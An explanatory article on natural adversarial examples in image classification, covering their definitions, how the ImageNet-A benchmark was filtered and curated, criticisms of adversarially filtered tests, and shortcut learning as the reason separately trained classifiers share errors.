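# Natural adversarial examples that combine features of several classes, and the benchmarks built from them

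## What counts as a natural adversarial example

A natural adversarial example is an ordinary, unaltered image that people can label correctly but an image classifier labels wrongly. The name comes from the better-known adversarial example, an image that someone has deliberately altered, often too slightly for the eye to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025), a paper on generating natural adversarial examples artificially, includes a photograph of a snail and its shadow that a standard classifier labels a cockroach.

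Many of these images contain something the classifier associates with the wrong answer, such as a background, a second object, a colour or an outline. This makes the errors seem explainable, and different classifiers often make them on the same images. It is not entirely clear which errors the term "natural adversarial example" covers, because researchers have used it for at least three different collections of images.

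### From pixels to confidence

An image classifier has a fixed menu of answers. Its input is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. A neural network passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic, whose constants training has adjusted, and the last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each class on the menu. The softmax function then turns the logits $l_1, \dots, l_n$ into probabilities:

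$$\text{softmax}(l)_i = \frac{\exp(l_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(l_j)}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one. Suppose a toy classifier has only three classes, candles, jack-o'-lanterns and toasters, and assigns an image the logits 5, 3 and 1. The exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, so the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Each probability is the classifier's confidence in that class, and the class with the highest confidence is its prediction.

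Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits (adding ten to all of them changes nothing), and because it uses exponentials, a modest gap gives near certainty. With two classes, a lead of about 7.4 yields 99.94%. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, show a candle that ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, labels a jack-o'-lantern with the same confidence, though the picture contains no pumpkin and no carved face. They write that a classifier would ideally be right 60% of the time when its confidence is 60%, but softmax doesn't guarantee this. It also has no option for "none of these". Meng (2017), in *MagNet*, gives the example of a handwritten-digit classifier, which has to output a digit even when the image contains none.

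Most work on natural adversarial examples uses the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, or some of them, as its label set. This dataset dates from 2012 and was used in the annual competition described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). It has about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The test labels are not public, so researchers normally measure accuracy on the validation images. That accuracy is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026).

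*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) reports that automated tools collected ImageNet's images from the web and gave each one a preliminary class based on the accompanying text. Crowd workers then checked whether the named object was in the picture, without seeing any alternative labels. A label of "computer mouse" therefore means only that a worker found a mouse, and one image with that label also contains objects from at least eleven other ImageNet-1K classes, including a keyboard, a printer and a desk. When Volkov and colleagues re-annotated the validation images, they found that a third showed objects of several classes, about 12% of the original labels were wrong, and 3.8% of the images showed nothing from the thousand classes.

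### The three definitions

Collins and colleagues sort adversarial examples into three sets. Let $\mathcal{I}_U$ be the set of all images a classifier accepts as input, and $\mathcal{I}_N$ the set of natural images among them. For an image $x$, let $f(x)$ be the class the classifier predicts and $\mathcal{O}(x)$ the true class, which is the one a perfect human labeller, the "oracle", would give. When $f(x)$ differs from $\mathcal{O}(x)$, $f(x)$ is the adversarial class.

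An unconstrained adversarial example is any input at all that the classifier gets wrong:

$$\mathcal{A}_U = \{x \in \mathcal{I}_U : f(x) \neq \mathcal{O}(x)\}$$

It makes no difference whether $x$ came from a camera, a drawing program or a generative model. A constrained adversarial example has to start from a natural image and stay close to it:

$$\mathcal{A}_C = \{x + \delta \in \mathcal{I}_U : x \in \mathcal{I}_N,\ \|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon,\ f(x+\delta) \neq \mathcal{O}(x+\delta)\}$$

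Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, a list of small changes to the pixel values, and $\|\delta\|_p$ measures its size, which is the Euclidean length of the list when $p = 2$ and the largest change to any single value when $p = \infty$. The limit $\epsilon$ is usually tiny. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to resist such perturbations, they allowed changes of at most 8 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

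A natural adversarial example, finally, is a natural image that the classifier gets wrong:

$$\mathcal{A}_N = \{x \in \mathcal{I}_N : f(x) \neq \mathcal{O}(x)\}$$

Every natural example is also a constrained one. For any $x$ in $\mathcal{A}_N$, the perturbation $\delta = 0$ is within any limit $\epsilon$ and leaves the image and its wrong prediction unchanged, so $x$ meets all the conditions for $\mathcal{A}_C$. Everything in $\mathcal{A}_C$ is a permitted input with a wrong prediction, so it is also in $\mathcal{A}_U$. Hence $\mathcal{A}_N \subseteq \mathcal{A}_C \subseteq \mathcal{A}_U$.

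Not much hangs on the first inclusion, because it depends on a drafting choice. The unconstrained definition comes from Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, who trained a generative network to make misleading digits and faces from scratch. Their definition of the perturbed kind has an extra clause: the starting image must be one that the classifier gets right. With a perturbation of zero, the classifier would have to be both right and wrong about the same image. So a natural error does not slip in that way, and for Song and colleagues it is an unrestricted adversarial example without, as a rule, being a perturbed one. ("Unrestricted" is their word for "unconstrained", and it is no more settled. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing such images on people, defines the term relative to a reference image, which leaves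 out images made from scratch, the very thing the term was coined for.)

### Test errors and wrong labels

Taken literally, the definition of $\mathcal{A}_N$ covers every mistake a classifier makes on an ordinary test set. Collins and colleagues accept this and call natural adversarial samples "test-time errors". The set therefore includes some uninteresting errors. If a classifier assigns 49% to the wrong breed of spaniel and 48% to the correct one, the photograph counts as a natural adversarial example, just as the candle does.

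The definition identifies a mistake by comparing the prediction with the oracle, but a benchmark compares it with the recorded label. Volkov and colleagues found a validation image of a suspension bridge labelled "pier", so a classifier that correctly answers "suspension bridge" is marked wrong. Such cases are common among the images that look hardest. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on the 50,000 validation images and found 1,892 on which all of them were marked wrong. Of those with a clear verdict from the new annotation, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, which is a problem for the definition because the oracle may return only one class. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object for which no model named a class that was present.

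Wrong labels are less of a problem for a single classifier. In Guo's tests, one ResNet-50 got about a quarter of the validation images wrong, and 28% of those had a wrong label. Most test errors by one ordinary network are therefore on correctly labeled images. But anyone who wants many hard natural adversarial examples can't simply collect the images that models get wrong.

### The narrower sense

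Dataset builders use the term more strictly. For ImageNet-A, the best-known collection, Hendrycks and colleagues wanted images that were clear to a human reviewer and showed only one class. They also dropped any image if either of two ResNet-50 filtering models gave its true class more than 15% confidence, which would have excluded the spaniel at 48%.

"Natural Adversarial Examples" also measures transfer, meaning that an image which fools one model also fools others that were not used to select it. Transfer was measured after the images had been selected and was not a condition for including them. DenseNet-121, a network of a different design, labelled only about 2% of the images correctly. This result is much of what makes the narrower sense interesting, because an error peculiar to one network may reveal nothing beyond that network.

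Membership in $\mathcal{A}_N$ also depends on the classifier $f$, so the set no longer includes an image when $f$ is a newer model that labels it correctly. ImageNet-A is a fixed dataset, so an image stays in it however later models label it. The claim "the model solves most natural adversarial examples" is therefore a contradiction under the set definition, but it makes sense when it refers to the dataset.

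### How the name has shifted

The phrase had an earlier meaning. In *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016) trained 40 networks on photographs of celebrities, one for each attribute such as "male" or "wearing a hat". Earlier research on adversarial images had started from a correct prediction and looked for a tiny change that made it wrong. They instead looked for images that a network got wrong but would get right after a tiny change, and called these natural adversarial images. In symbols, an image $x'$ with correct label $y$ is a natural adversarial image for a network $f$ if $f(x') \neq y$ but $f(x' + \eta') = y$ for some perturbation $\eta'$ that people cannot see. In one example, the network classifies a man as a woman, but an invisible change to the image corrects the error.

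Such images made up nearly 73% of the training images that the networks got wrong. One search method found 2,918 cases after two passes through the training data, and 1,639 of these remained after training had converged. Rozsa and colleagues found this surprising, because a small adjustment to the network should be enough to fix such a small error.

In the 2016 sense, a misclassified image qualifies if it has a correctly classified neighbour, regardless of how odd the error looks to a person. The later sense, used for ImageNet-A, involves no test of neighbours. One image could well satisfy both, since small perturbations can flip confident predictions too. The older idea still appears occasionally. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025), a paper on robustness to perturbations, raises the question of whether a misclassified original with a correctly classified neighbour should itself count as the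 adversarial point.

A year after the facial-attributes paper, Meng excluded natural errors by requiring adversarial examples to lie outside the set of naturally occurring examples, so the inclusion $\mathcal{A}_N \subseteq \mathcal{A}_C$ does not apply. Meng granted that an attacker might look for natural images that a classifier gets wrong, but called them "not interesting adversarial examples" for two reasons. They were already known as testing errors and reflected poor generalisation, and finding them by brute force would require people to collect and label enormous numbers of ordinary images.

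The second reason is weaker now, because websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr hold millions of photographs that users have labelled or tagged, and Hendrycks and colleagues drew on these. They also had a partial answer to the first reason. A real-world attacker can submit any input, and the easiest attack may be to pick an unaltered picture that the classifier already gets wrong. On this view, the adversary's role is to choose the picture. That justifies the word "adversarial" for a collection that somebody has selected against a model. It is a weaker reason to apply the word to every error on a test set that nobody selected in this way, so Meng's complaint still has some force there.

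The 2019 usage caught on anyway. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for real-world examples that fool models without intentional modification. *NaturalBench* (2024) extends it to questions about natural images that people find easy but vision-language models get wrong. Without "natural", "adversarial example" still usually means a deliberately altered input, as in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026).

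### Four ways to carry a feature of another class

None of these definitions mentions the content of the image. Some natural adversarial examples are hard simply because of fog, poor focus or a plant in the way. Many others contain a feature of the adversarial class, where a feature is any property of an image that shifts a classifier's prediction. It can get into the picture in four ways:

1. As a second object. Hummingbird feeders often appear in photographs of hummingbirds, and a feeder in the frame can draw the prediction "hummingbird" when there is no bird.
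2. As a background. A school bus on a road between snowbanks comes out as a snowplow.
3. As a texture or colour. A dragonfly comes out as a banana, presumably because of a yellow shovel nearby.
4. As a similar shape or part. A power switch, which is an upright rectangular box, comes out as a pay phone.

The feeder and the snow are also shortcuts, features that are correlated with a class in the training images but don't make anything a member of it. The four kinds overlap somewhat. The yellow shovel is both a second object and a patch of colour, and Hendrycks and colleagues list the feeder among background elements. To find out which property affected the prediction, someone has to change one property, leave the others alone, and run the classifier again, because the photograph alone doesn't show it.

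## How ImageNet-A was built

ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues collected for the paper they posted in 2019 and published at a computer-vision conference in 2021. The candle that ResNet-50 labels a jack-o'-lantern is one of them. The researchers downloaded far more photographs than they needed, discarded every one that a fixed classifier got right, and had people pick the clear pictures from the rest. The details of these steps determine which kinds of error end up in the dataset.

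### The 200 classes

Hendrycks and colleagues used 200 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K, chosen so that confusing any two would be an egregious error. In their example, confusing Norwich and Norfolk terriers is much less serious than mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. They also left out rare classes (snow leopard), things that have changed a lot since 2012 (iPod), coarse classes (spiral), things usually in the background (valley), and groups of classes that overlap, such as sink, medicine cabinet, pill bottle and band-aid.

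ImageNet-1K has more than a hundred breeds of dog, while Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues list only five for ImageNet-A in *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*: Chihuahua, golden retriever, Rottweiler, German shepherd and pug. (The document prints two class lists under the same heading. The one that begins with stingray and goldfinch fits the paper; the other includes snow leopard.) Some similar classes remain, including two lizards, the common iguana and the agama, and three kinds of butterfly. But ImageNet-A gives a classifier far fewer chances to make an understandable mistake than ImageNet-1K does.

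### Downloads and filters

The photographs came from iNaturalist (for wildlife), Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. ImageNet's own test set has 100 images per class, which would have been too few. Ordinary classifiers get more than 90% of the images in these 200 classes right, which leaves fewer than ten errors per class on average. Some classes would have had no images left after the first round of filtering.

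The researchers filtered the images with two ResNet-50 networks trained on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. They trained one further on the 200 chosen classes. They left the other unchanged but applied the softmax function only to its logits for those 200 classes, which divided all of its confidence among them. Neither network could predict any of the other 800 classes.

Each network classified ten crops of every image, normally the four corners and the centre, plus the mirror image of each. An image stayed in the dataset only if both networks misclassified all ten crops. This removes pictures that fool a classifier only because of how they were framed.

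They also discarded an image if either network gave the true class more than 15% confidence. They did this to imitate an untargeted adversarial attack, which pushes a classifier away from the true class without targeting a particular wrong one.

At this point some confusions, such as Persian cat and lynx, were heavily over-represented. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a dense confusion matrix, meaning one with errors spread across many pairs of true and predicted classes, so they kept at most 15 images of any one confusion. This left a shortlist for people to choose from.

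Graduate students chose the images over several months. Basart (2021), who co-wrote the ImageNet-A paper, explains in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* that the students memorised the classes so that they could keep to pictures of a single, recognisable object. Other researchers still found faulty labels later.

### The dragonflies

Hendrycks and colleagues give the numbers for one class, the dragonfly, from start to finish:

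| Stage | Images left | Share of previous stage | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 | | 100% |
| After the basic ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| On the shortlist | 1,452 | 16.3% | 1.8% |
| Chosen by hand | 80 | 5.5% | 0.1% |

About one in a thousand of the downloaded dragonfly images made it into the dataset. The last cut removed the largest share of images, but it is the least informative, because hundreds more on the shortlist would have qualified. The students stopped at 80 because they had enough dragonflies, already more than twice the class average of 37.5.

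If a "confusion" is a pair of true class and predicted class, as the example of the cat and the lynx suggests, then at most 15 of the 1,452 dragonfly photographs in the shortlist can share a wrong prediction. ResNet-50 must therefore have mistaken dragonflies for at least 97 of the 199 other classes.

### How far the images are from ImageNet

To check how different the new images were, Hendrycks and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A trained network turns each image into a list of numbers, its position in the network's feature space. For each of the two sets of images, one computes the average position $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the positions spread out around the average. Then

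$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term grows as the averages move apart, and the second grows as the spreads become more different (Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries). Two identical sets have an FID of zero. The FID is about 1 between ImageNet's own validation and test sets, and about 50 between ImageNet-A and ImageNet.

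Several things could contribute to this large gap. The photographs come from other websites, some are from later years, and they were filtered. Filtering alone would probably produce some distance, because FID uses the features of a trained network. If one network mistakes a dragonfly in a photograph for a banana, the photograph's features in another network are probably unusual for a dragonfly too. The FID of the unfiltered downloads would help separate these causes.

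Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people get about 90% of the images right, so whatever misleads the networks affects people much less. People still get some wrong, even though a person approved every image, because approving an image is easier than labeling it. A student going through a shortlist of dragonflies already knows what to look for, while someone labeling the same picture from scratch has 200 classes to choose from.

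### What the selection puts into the data

The 15% threshold guarantees that the two filtering networks put at least 85% of their confidence on wrong classes for every image in ImageNet-A. Their low confidence in the true class is therefore a result of the selection, not a finding about the networks. The threshold doesn't require the misplaced confidence to fall on a single class. An image of a dragonfly with 14% on dragonfly, 16% on banana and the remaining 70% scattered over everything else would pass. The candle, with 99.94% on jack-o'-lantern, is much more extreme than the rule required, so a near-certain wrong answer like that one is a finding about the classifier.

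The oddness of the errors is harder to interpret. The choice of classes had already removed most of the dog breeds and other lookalikes, and the cap then reduced the confusions that were still common. A cap can drastically change the mix of errors. In an invented example, a network makes 10,000 errors on dragonflies. It labels 9,000 of the images as one of three other insects, and the remaining 1,000 errors are spread evenly over the other 196 classes, about five to each. A cap of 15 per wrong class leaves 45 of the insect errors and all 1,000 of the others, so the share of errors outside those three insects rises from 10% to 96%.

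ImageNet-A doesn't show how often a classifier's ordinary mistakes involve unrelated classes, because its images were hand-picked and capped at 15 per confusion. Measuring that would require counting the errors on the downloaded images before this selection, preferably with the terrier classes included. The dataset does show that such mistakes exist in great variety, since 7,500 images with at most 15 per confusion must contain at least 500 different confusions.

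The selection also makes it hard to judge the causes of errors. Hendrycks and colleagues listed failure modes, such as the link between feeders and hummingbirds, after viewing tens of thousands of candidate images, all of which had fooled a network. These images alone don't show how many feeders a network labelled correctly, so they can't show how strong the association is.

### Filtration in language datasets

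Researchers call this kind of selection adversarial filtration. They were already using it on language datasets before ImageNet-A, because they worried that models were finding the right answers through accidental clues in the wording. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, introduced "Adversarial Filtering" for a set of multiple-choice questions in which a model has to pick the most plausible continuation of a video caption. They used a language model to write 1,023 wrong endings for each caption. Then they trained a group of simple classifiers, which could only pick up on style, on part of the data and tested them on the rest. They replaced wrong endings that the classifiers easily identified with ones that the classifiers scored as more plausible, and repeated this until the classifiers' accuracy had dropped from about 60% to near chance. Finally, crowd workers checked the questions.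 People could answer 88% of them, while the best models of the time could answer fewer than 60%.

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, replaced the swapping with plain deletion, in an algorithm they named AFLite. Their dataset consists of puzzles of the kind where a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the model has to decide what "it" is. One round of AFLite works as follows:

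1. Train 64 simple classifiers, each on a different random sample of 10,000 puzzles. They see only a language model's numerical summary of each puzzle.
2. Have each classifier predict the answers to the puzzles outside its own sample.
3. Give each puzzle a score, the fraction of those predictions that were correct.
4. Delete the 500 puzzles with the highest scores, provided that the scores are at least 0.75.

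The rounds stop when fewer than 500 puzzles reach that score, or when too few puzzles remain to train on. The filtered dataset had 12,282 of the 43,972 puzzles that the researchers released.

Basart says that language researchers used filtration to remove only the easiest examples, while ImageNet-A keeps only the hardest. The thresholds are consistent with this contrast, since AFLite keeps a puzzle that the classifiers solve 70% of the time, but ImageNet-A excludes a photograph if even one crop out of twenty is classified correctly. However, "only the easiest" slightly understates AFLite's filtering, which removed more than 70% of the puzzles.

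Another difference, possibly a more important one, is the data that models train on. *HellaSwag* (2019), a harder successor to SWAG, describes the goal of filtering as a dataset that stays difficult however one splits it into training and test examples. Models therefore train on the same sort of data they are tested on. ImageNet-A is only a test set, and the models tested on it have normally trained on unfiltered ImageNet images. A low score can therefore mean that the images are hard, that they are unlike anything in training, or both.

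In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) used the language method, AFLite, to filter ImageNet down to 40% of its data. The remaining images were more varied, and included chickadees in unusual poses and a butterfly's cocoon among the monarch butterflies. EfficientNet-B7, a strong network at the time, scored 84.4% on the original dataset and 63.5% on the filtered one. Training it on a random 40% of ImageNet lowered its accuracy by less than six points, so most of the drop comes from the filtering. The filtered dataset is still much easier than ImageNet-A.

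Basart also says that AFLite's examples, unlike those in ImageNet-A, don't transfer to weaker models, but in at least one case they did. Le Bras and colleagues used the language model RoBERTa to filter SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. RoBERTa got 62.6% of the questions that remained right, the weaker BERT got 57.0%, and an older and weaker model got 51.9%.

### Objections to filtered tests

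The most general criticism comes from language research. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that collecting examples on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. One of their reasons is that a filtered test can favor a model that is different from the filtering model but no better. Suppose two new classifiers each get 90% of the downloaded photographs right, as the filtering model does. The first makes the same mistakes as the filtering model, and the second makes its mistakes independently. On the photographs that the filtering model got wrong, the first classifier scores 0% and the second 90%, though they are equally accurate overall.

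Hendrycks and colleagues' best answer to this is that the mistakes transfer between networks. If networks made their mistakes independently, DenseNet-121 would have done about as well on ImageNet-A as on ordinary images, but it scored 2%. The mistakes are mostly shared, at least among networks trained on ImageNet-1K. Bowman and Dahl suggest that someone could game a filtered test by training a model on data that wasn't used to train the filtering model. Hendrycks and colleagues tried something close to this for another purpose. They trained a ResNet-50 on a large collection of scenes and then on ImageNet-1K, and it still got fewer than 2% right. Because its training included ImageNet-1K, this result doesn't settle how a model trained without ImageNet-1K would do.

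One criticism of ImageNet-A is that its difficulty depends on the strength of the filtering model. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared many models and found a "knee" in the results. Models that are worse than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet images score close to chance on ImageNet-A, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Among the better models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet goes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. They point out that much the same happened to SWAG, where the best model scored 59% at release and BERT scored 86% two months later, slightly more than a human expert.

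The knee in the curve means that the first gains are easy. The filter pushed ResNet-50's score close to zero, so a model that is slightly better, or just somewhat different, will almost certainly score higher. Fast progress doesn't prove that the test was bad, though, since the new models may really have overcome a weakness that the old ones shared.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language datasets with 18 different models in turn and tested all 18 on the results. Stronger filtering models generally produced harder tests. But the ranking of the tested models changed with the filter, and a model nearly always ranked lower on tests it had filtered itself. On two of the datasets, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% under the strongest filters, little better than guessing, so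 a handful of questions could reorder them. Phang and colleagues still think filtered tests can be useful, but they advise comparing many models and not judging a test's difficulty by the model that filtered it. For ImageNet-A, this means ignoring the scores of the two filtering networks, which are zero by construction, and being wary of the scores of other ResNet-50s.

They also found that the filter favours questions on which human annotators disagree. Guo's finding about wrong labels in ImageNet points to the same danger. ImageNet-A is less exposed to it than a dataset filtered only by an algorithm, because students spent months checking the images after the filter was applied. Le Bras and colleagues, who had no such step, defend their method by noting that human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8% on the filtered SNLI, while RoBERTa's fell by 30 points. They concede that the filter may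 also have removed questions that were simply easy.

Bowman and Dahl also object that filtering removes whatever the filtering model already classifies correctly, and neither transfer nor careful labelling solves this problem. A new classifier could become much worse at plain, well-lit photographs of dragonflies without scoring any lower on ImageNet-A. Reporting its accuracy on ordinary images of the same 200 classes as well would reveal the decline, and Taori and colleagues set up their comparison this way.

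## How features of another class lead to the wrong label

A classifier learns to recognise snowplows from labelled pictures, many of which presumably contain snow. Training rewards it for using the snow just as it does for using the plow. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues call this shortcut learning (*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, 2020). The usual explanation for natural adversarial examples is that the classifier takes such a shortcut, choosing another class because the picture contains a feature that goes with it. This is probably right for many images, though most of the evidence consists of examples.

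### Training rewards whatever predicts the label

To demonstrate the problem, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer went with shape. People take the task to be about shape, but at least two other rules fit the training images equally well. One uses position, and the other uses the number of white pixels, which was lower for moons because they were smaller. An ordinary test can't distinguish these rules because its images come from the same source as the training images.

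The arithmetic of training explains why. In most image classifiers, the last layer computes the score of each class as a weighted sum of features. If $h_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ in the picture and $w_{kj}$ is its weight for class $k$, the score is $l_k = \sum_j w_{kj} h_j$, usually plus a constant. Training lowers the loss $-\log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the classifier's confidence in the labelled class. One step on a picture of class $k$ changes each weight for that class by

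$$\Delta w_{kj} = \eta\,(1 - p_k)\,h_j$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Nothing in this formula depends on whether a feature defines the class. If the blade and the snow are equally strong in a picture of a snowplow, both weights rise by the same amount. A picture of a school bus in snow would lower the snow's weight for "snowplow" again, but a training set with few such pictures won't lower it much.

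The factor $1 - p_k$ shrinks as the classifier becomes confident. If snow is enough to classify the snowplows correctly, further training does little to teach the classifier about blades. Geirhos and colleagues similarly argue that this loss tends to make networks stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built a dataset of handwritten digits in which colour predicted the training labels better than shape did. The task was to classify each digit as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so recognising every digit correctly would give 75% accuracy, and coloured the digits red or green. Colour matched the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of another, but in only 10% of the test set. Networks trained in the ordinary way relied on colour and got 87.4% of the training images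 right, but only 17.1% of the test images. Networks trained on grey copies, which had no colour to rely on, got about 73% of both.

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a training method that favours correlations that hold equally well in several training sets, and it raised the test score to 66.9%. However, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) cites evidence that ordinary training was still the best available method on many problems where the test data differ from the training data.

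The shortcuts in ImageNet arise unintentionally from which things appear together in the world and what people photograph. Cows mostly stand on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues note that networks can fail to recognise a cow on a beach. They also argue that a much larger dataset doesn't remove such correlations, which makes sense if the extra photographs also show cows on grass.

### A school bus in the snow

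The school bus that comes out as a snowplow makes a convenient example. Suppose that three features affect the scores of the two classes, with these invented numbers:

| Feature | Adds to "school bus" | Adds to "snowplow" |
|---|---|---|
| Bus body | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary road | 1.0 | 0 |
| Snowbank | 0 | 3.5 |

A school bus on an ordinary road scores 4.0 for "school bus" and 1.5 for "snowplow", so the confidence in "school bus" is $1/(1 + e^{-2.5})$, or about 0.92. In snow that hides the road, "school bus" scores 3.0 and "snowplow" 5.0, and the confidence in "school bus" falls to $1/(1 + e^{2})$, or about 0.12. ImageNet-A's filter keeps the picture because this confidence is below 15%.

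The bus body adds 3.0 to "school bus" in both pictures, so the classifier does detect the bus, but the snow outweighs it. The bus also contributes to the error by adding 1.5 to "snowplow", perhaps because it is a large vehicle on a road. Without that 1.5, the confidence in "school bus" would be 0.38. The classifier would still choose the wrong label, but the filter would discard the picture.

A snowbank that contributes more than 1.5 is enough to change the label, but it must contribute more than about 3.2 for the picture to pass the filter. So ImageNet-A should contain the stronger cases and leave out many milder ones with the same cause. Real networks have many more classes than this example, and snow can also change how earlier layers respond to the bus, so the contributions don't simply add up.

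*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar experiment on real photographs. The researchers cut objects out of ImageNet images and pasted them onto randomly chosen backgrounds. An ordinary classifier labelled a jay on a beach as a sea lion. The researchers chose this example because their own method classified it correctly, so it shows that a background can cause this kind of error, but not that it is common.

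### The catalogue of failures

Hendrycks and colleagues describe several kinds of failure among the candidate images for ImageNet-A. In some, the classifier applies a class too broadly. It labels bicycles, and even circles, as tricycles, and keyboards and calculators as digital clocks. It also labels thin lines spreading out from a point as a harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders, and metal as a sundial.

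The limited set of classes may partly explain these errors. Bicycles, keyboards and calculators are not among the 200 classes that the filtering models could choose from. If the most prominent thing in a picture is a bicycle, "tricycle" may be the closest answer available.

Colour and texture account for other errors, such as labelling the dragonfly a banana. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on one photograph that a classifier had labelled "banana" with high confidence. When they changed only its colours, the classifier labelled it correctly. This is much stronger evidence than the picture's appearance alone, because it shows that the prediction depended on colour.

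The classifiers also link classes with things that often appear alongside them. Besides linking feeders with hummingbirds, they link wood with nails, leafy branches with capuchin monkeys, snow with shovels, and dumpsters with garbage trucks. These are the clearest candidates for shortcuts, since a plank is not a nail but often appears in photographs of nails. People can also serve as shortcuts. According to *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), vision transformers, a newer type of network, tend to focus on the person rather than the labeled object in pictures from ImageNet's sports-related classes.

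The last failure fits the explanation less well. Hendrycks and colleagues found that predictions for a swimming alligator changed erratically from frame to frame and included cliff, lynx and fox squirrel. A stable association between a feature and a class ought to give a fairly stable answer, even if one could invent an explanation for each label, such as rough grey skin for the cliff. It seems more likely that no class had much support and that small changes in the framing determined which one scored highest.

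### Three heatmaps

Collins and colleagues went further with the bus, the snail and the power switch. For each photograph they computed the gradient

$$\nabla_x \log p(\tilde{y} \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the image and $\tilde{y}$ is the adversarial class. The gradient measures how much the log of the confidence in the wrong class would change after a tiny change to each pixel. As a heatmap, it is brightest where the prediction is most sensitive.

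For "snowplow", the bright areas were around the bus and the snowbanks. For "cockroach", they were on the snail and its shadow, and for "pay phone", on the switch itself. Collins and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 takes a vehicle next to banks of snow as a sign of a snowplow, a dark oval shape as a sign of a cockroach, and an upright box as a sign of a pay phone. (They present all three photographs as coming from ImageNet-A, though neither "switch" nor "pay phone" is in that dataset's printed class lists.)

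The heatmaps are consistent with these suggestions, but they are weaker evidence than they look. With only two classes, the gradient works out to

$$(1 - p_{\text{plow}})\,\nabla_x (l_{\text{plow}} - l_{\text{bus}})$$

An area can therefore be bright because it affects the score for "snowplow" or because it affects the score for "school bus". The bus would probably be bright even if it had no effect on the "snowplow" score, since it is the main evidence for the correct answer. The same is true of the switch. The snowbanks are more informative, because there is no obvious reason for them to be evidence of a school bus.

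A gradient also describes only the effect of tiny changes to an image, and removing a snowbank is a large change. Covering the snow and running the classifier again would be a more direct test, as it was with the colours of the "banana".

### Why separately trained models make the same mistakes

Collins and colleagues explain transfer by the same mechanism. They argue that different datasets contain the same correlations, so classifiers trained separately learn the same shortcuts. Many people photograph hummingbirds at feeders, so a second collection of photographs would contain feeders too. The coloured digits show how strong the effect can be. If two networks each get 83% of the same test images wrong, both must be wrong on at least 66% of the images. Since there are only two possible answers, they also give the same wrong answer on those images.

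However, the original transfer results don't show that shortcuts carry over between datasets, because all the networks involved had trained on ImageNet-1K.

Wrong labels are another possible explanation, because every good classifier will appear to make the same mistake on a mislabeled image. Guo had an annotator label a sample of ImageNet-A without seeing the official labels, and estimated that 10% of the official labels were wrong (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%), about the same as in ImageNet's validation set. DenseNet-121 got about 98% of ImageNet-A wrong, so most of its errors must have another cause.

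The images could also simply be hard. Recent work clearly shows that networks tend to fail on the same inputs, but that alone doesn't explain why. *RBT4DNN* (2025) tested three ImageNet classifiers on generated images, and 36.3% of the 932 failures were common to all three. Each classifier passed at least 93.7% of every set of tests, so if they had failed independently, they would have shared fewer than 1% of the failures.

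*Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) describes the same pattern in hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light at each pixel. Ten networks with different architectures classified each pixel. Seven or more networks misclassified 30% of the pixels that at least one got wrong. In one run, all ten misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, nearly all from two classes. Changing the architecture evidently didn't eliminate the confusion. The paper traces it to the spectra of the classes, so the errors may well come from features that two classes share.

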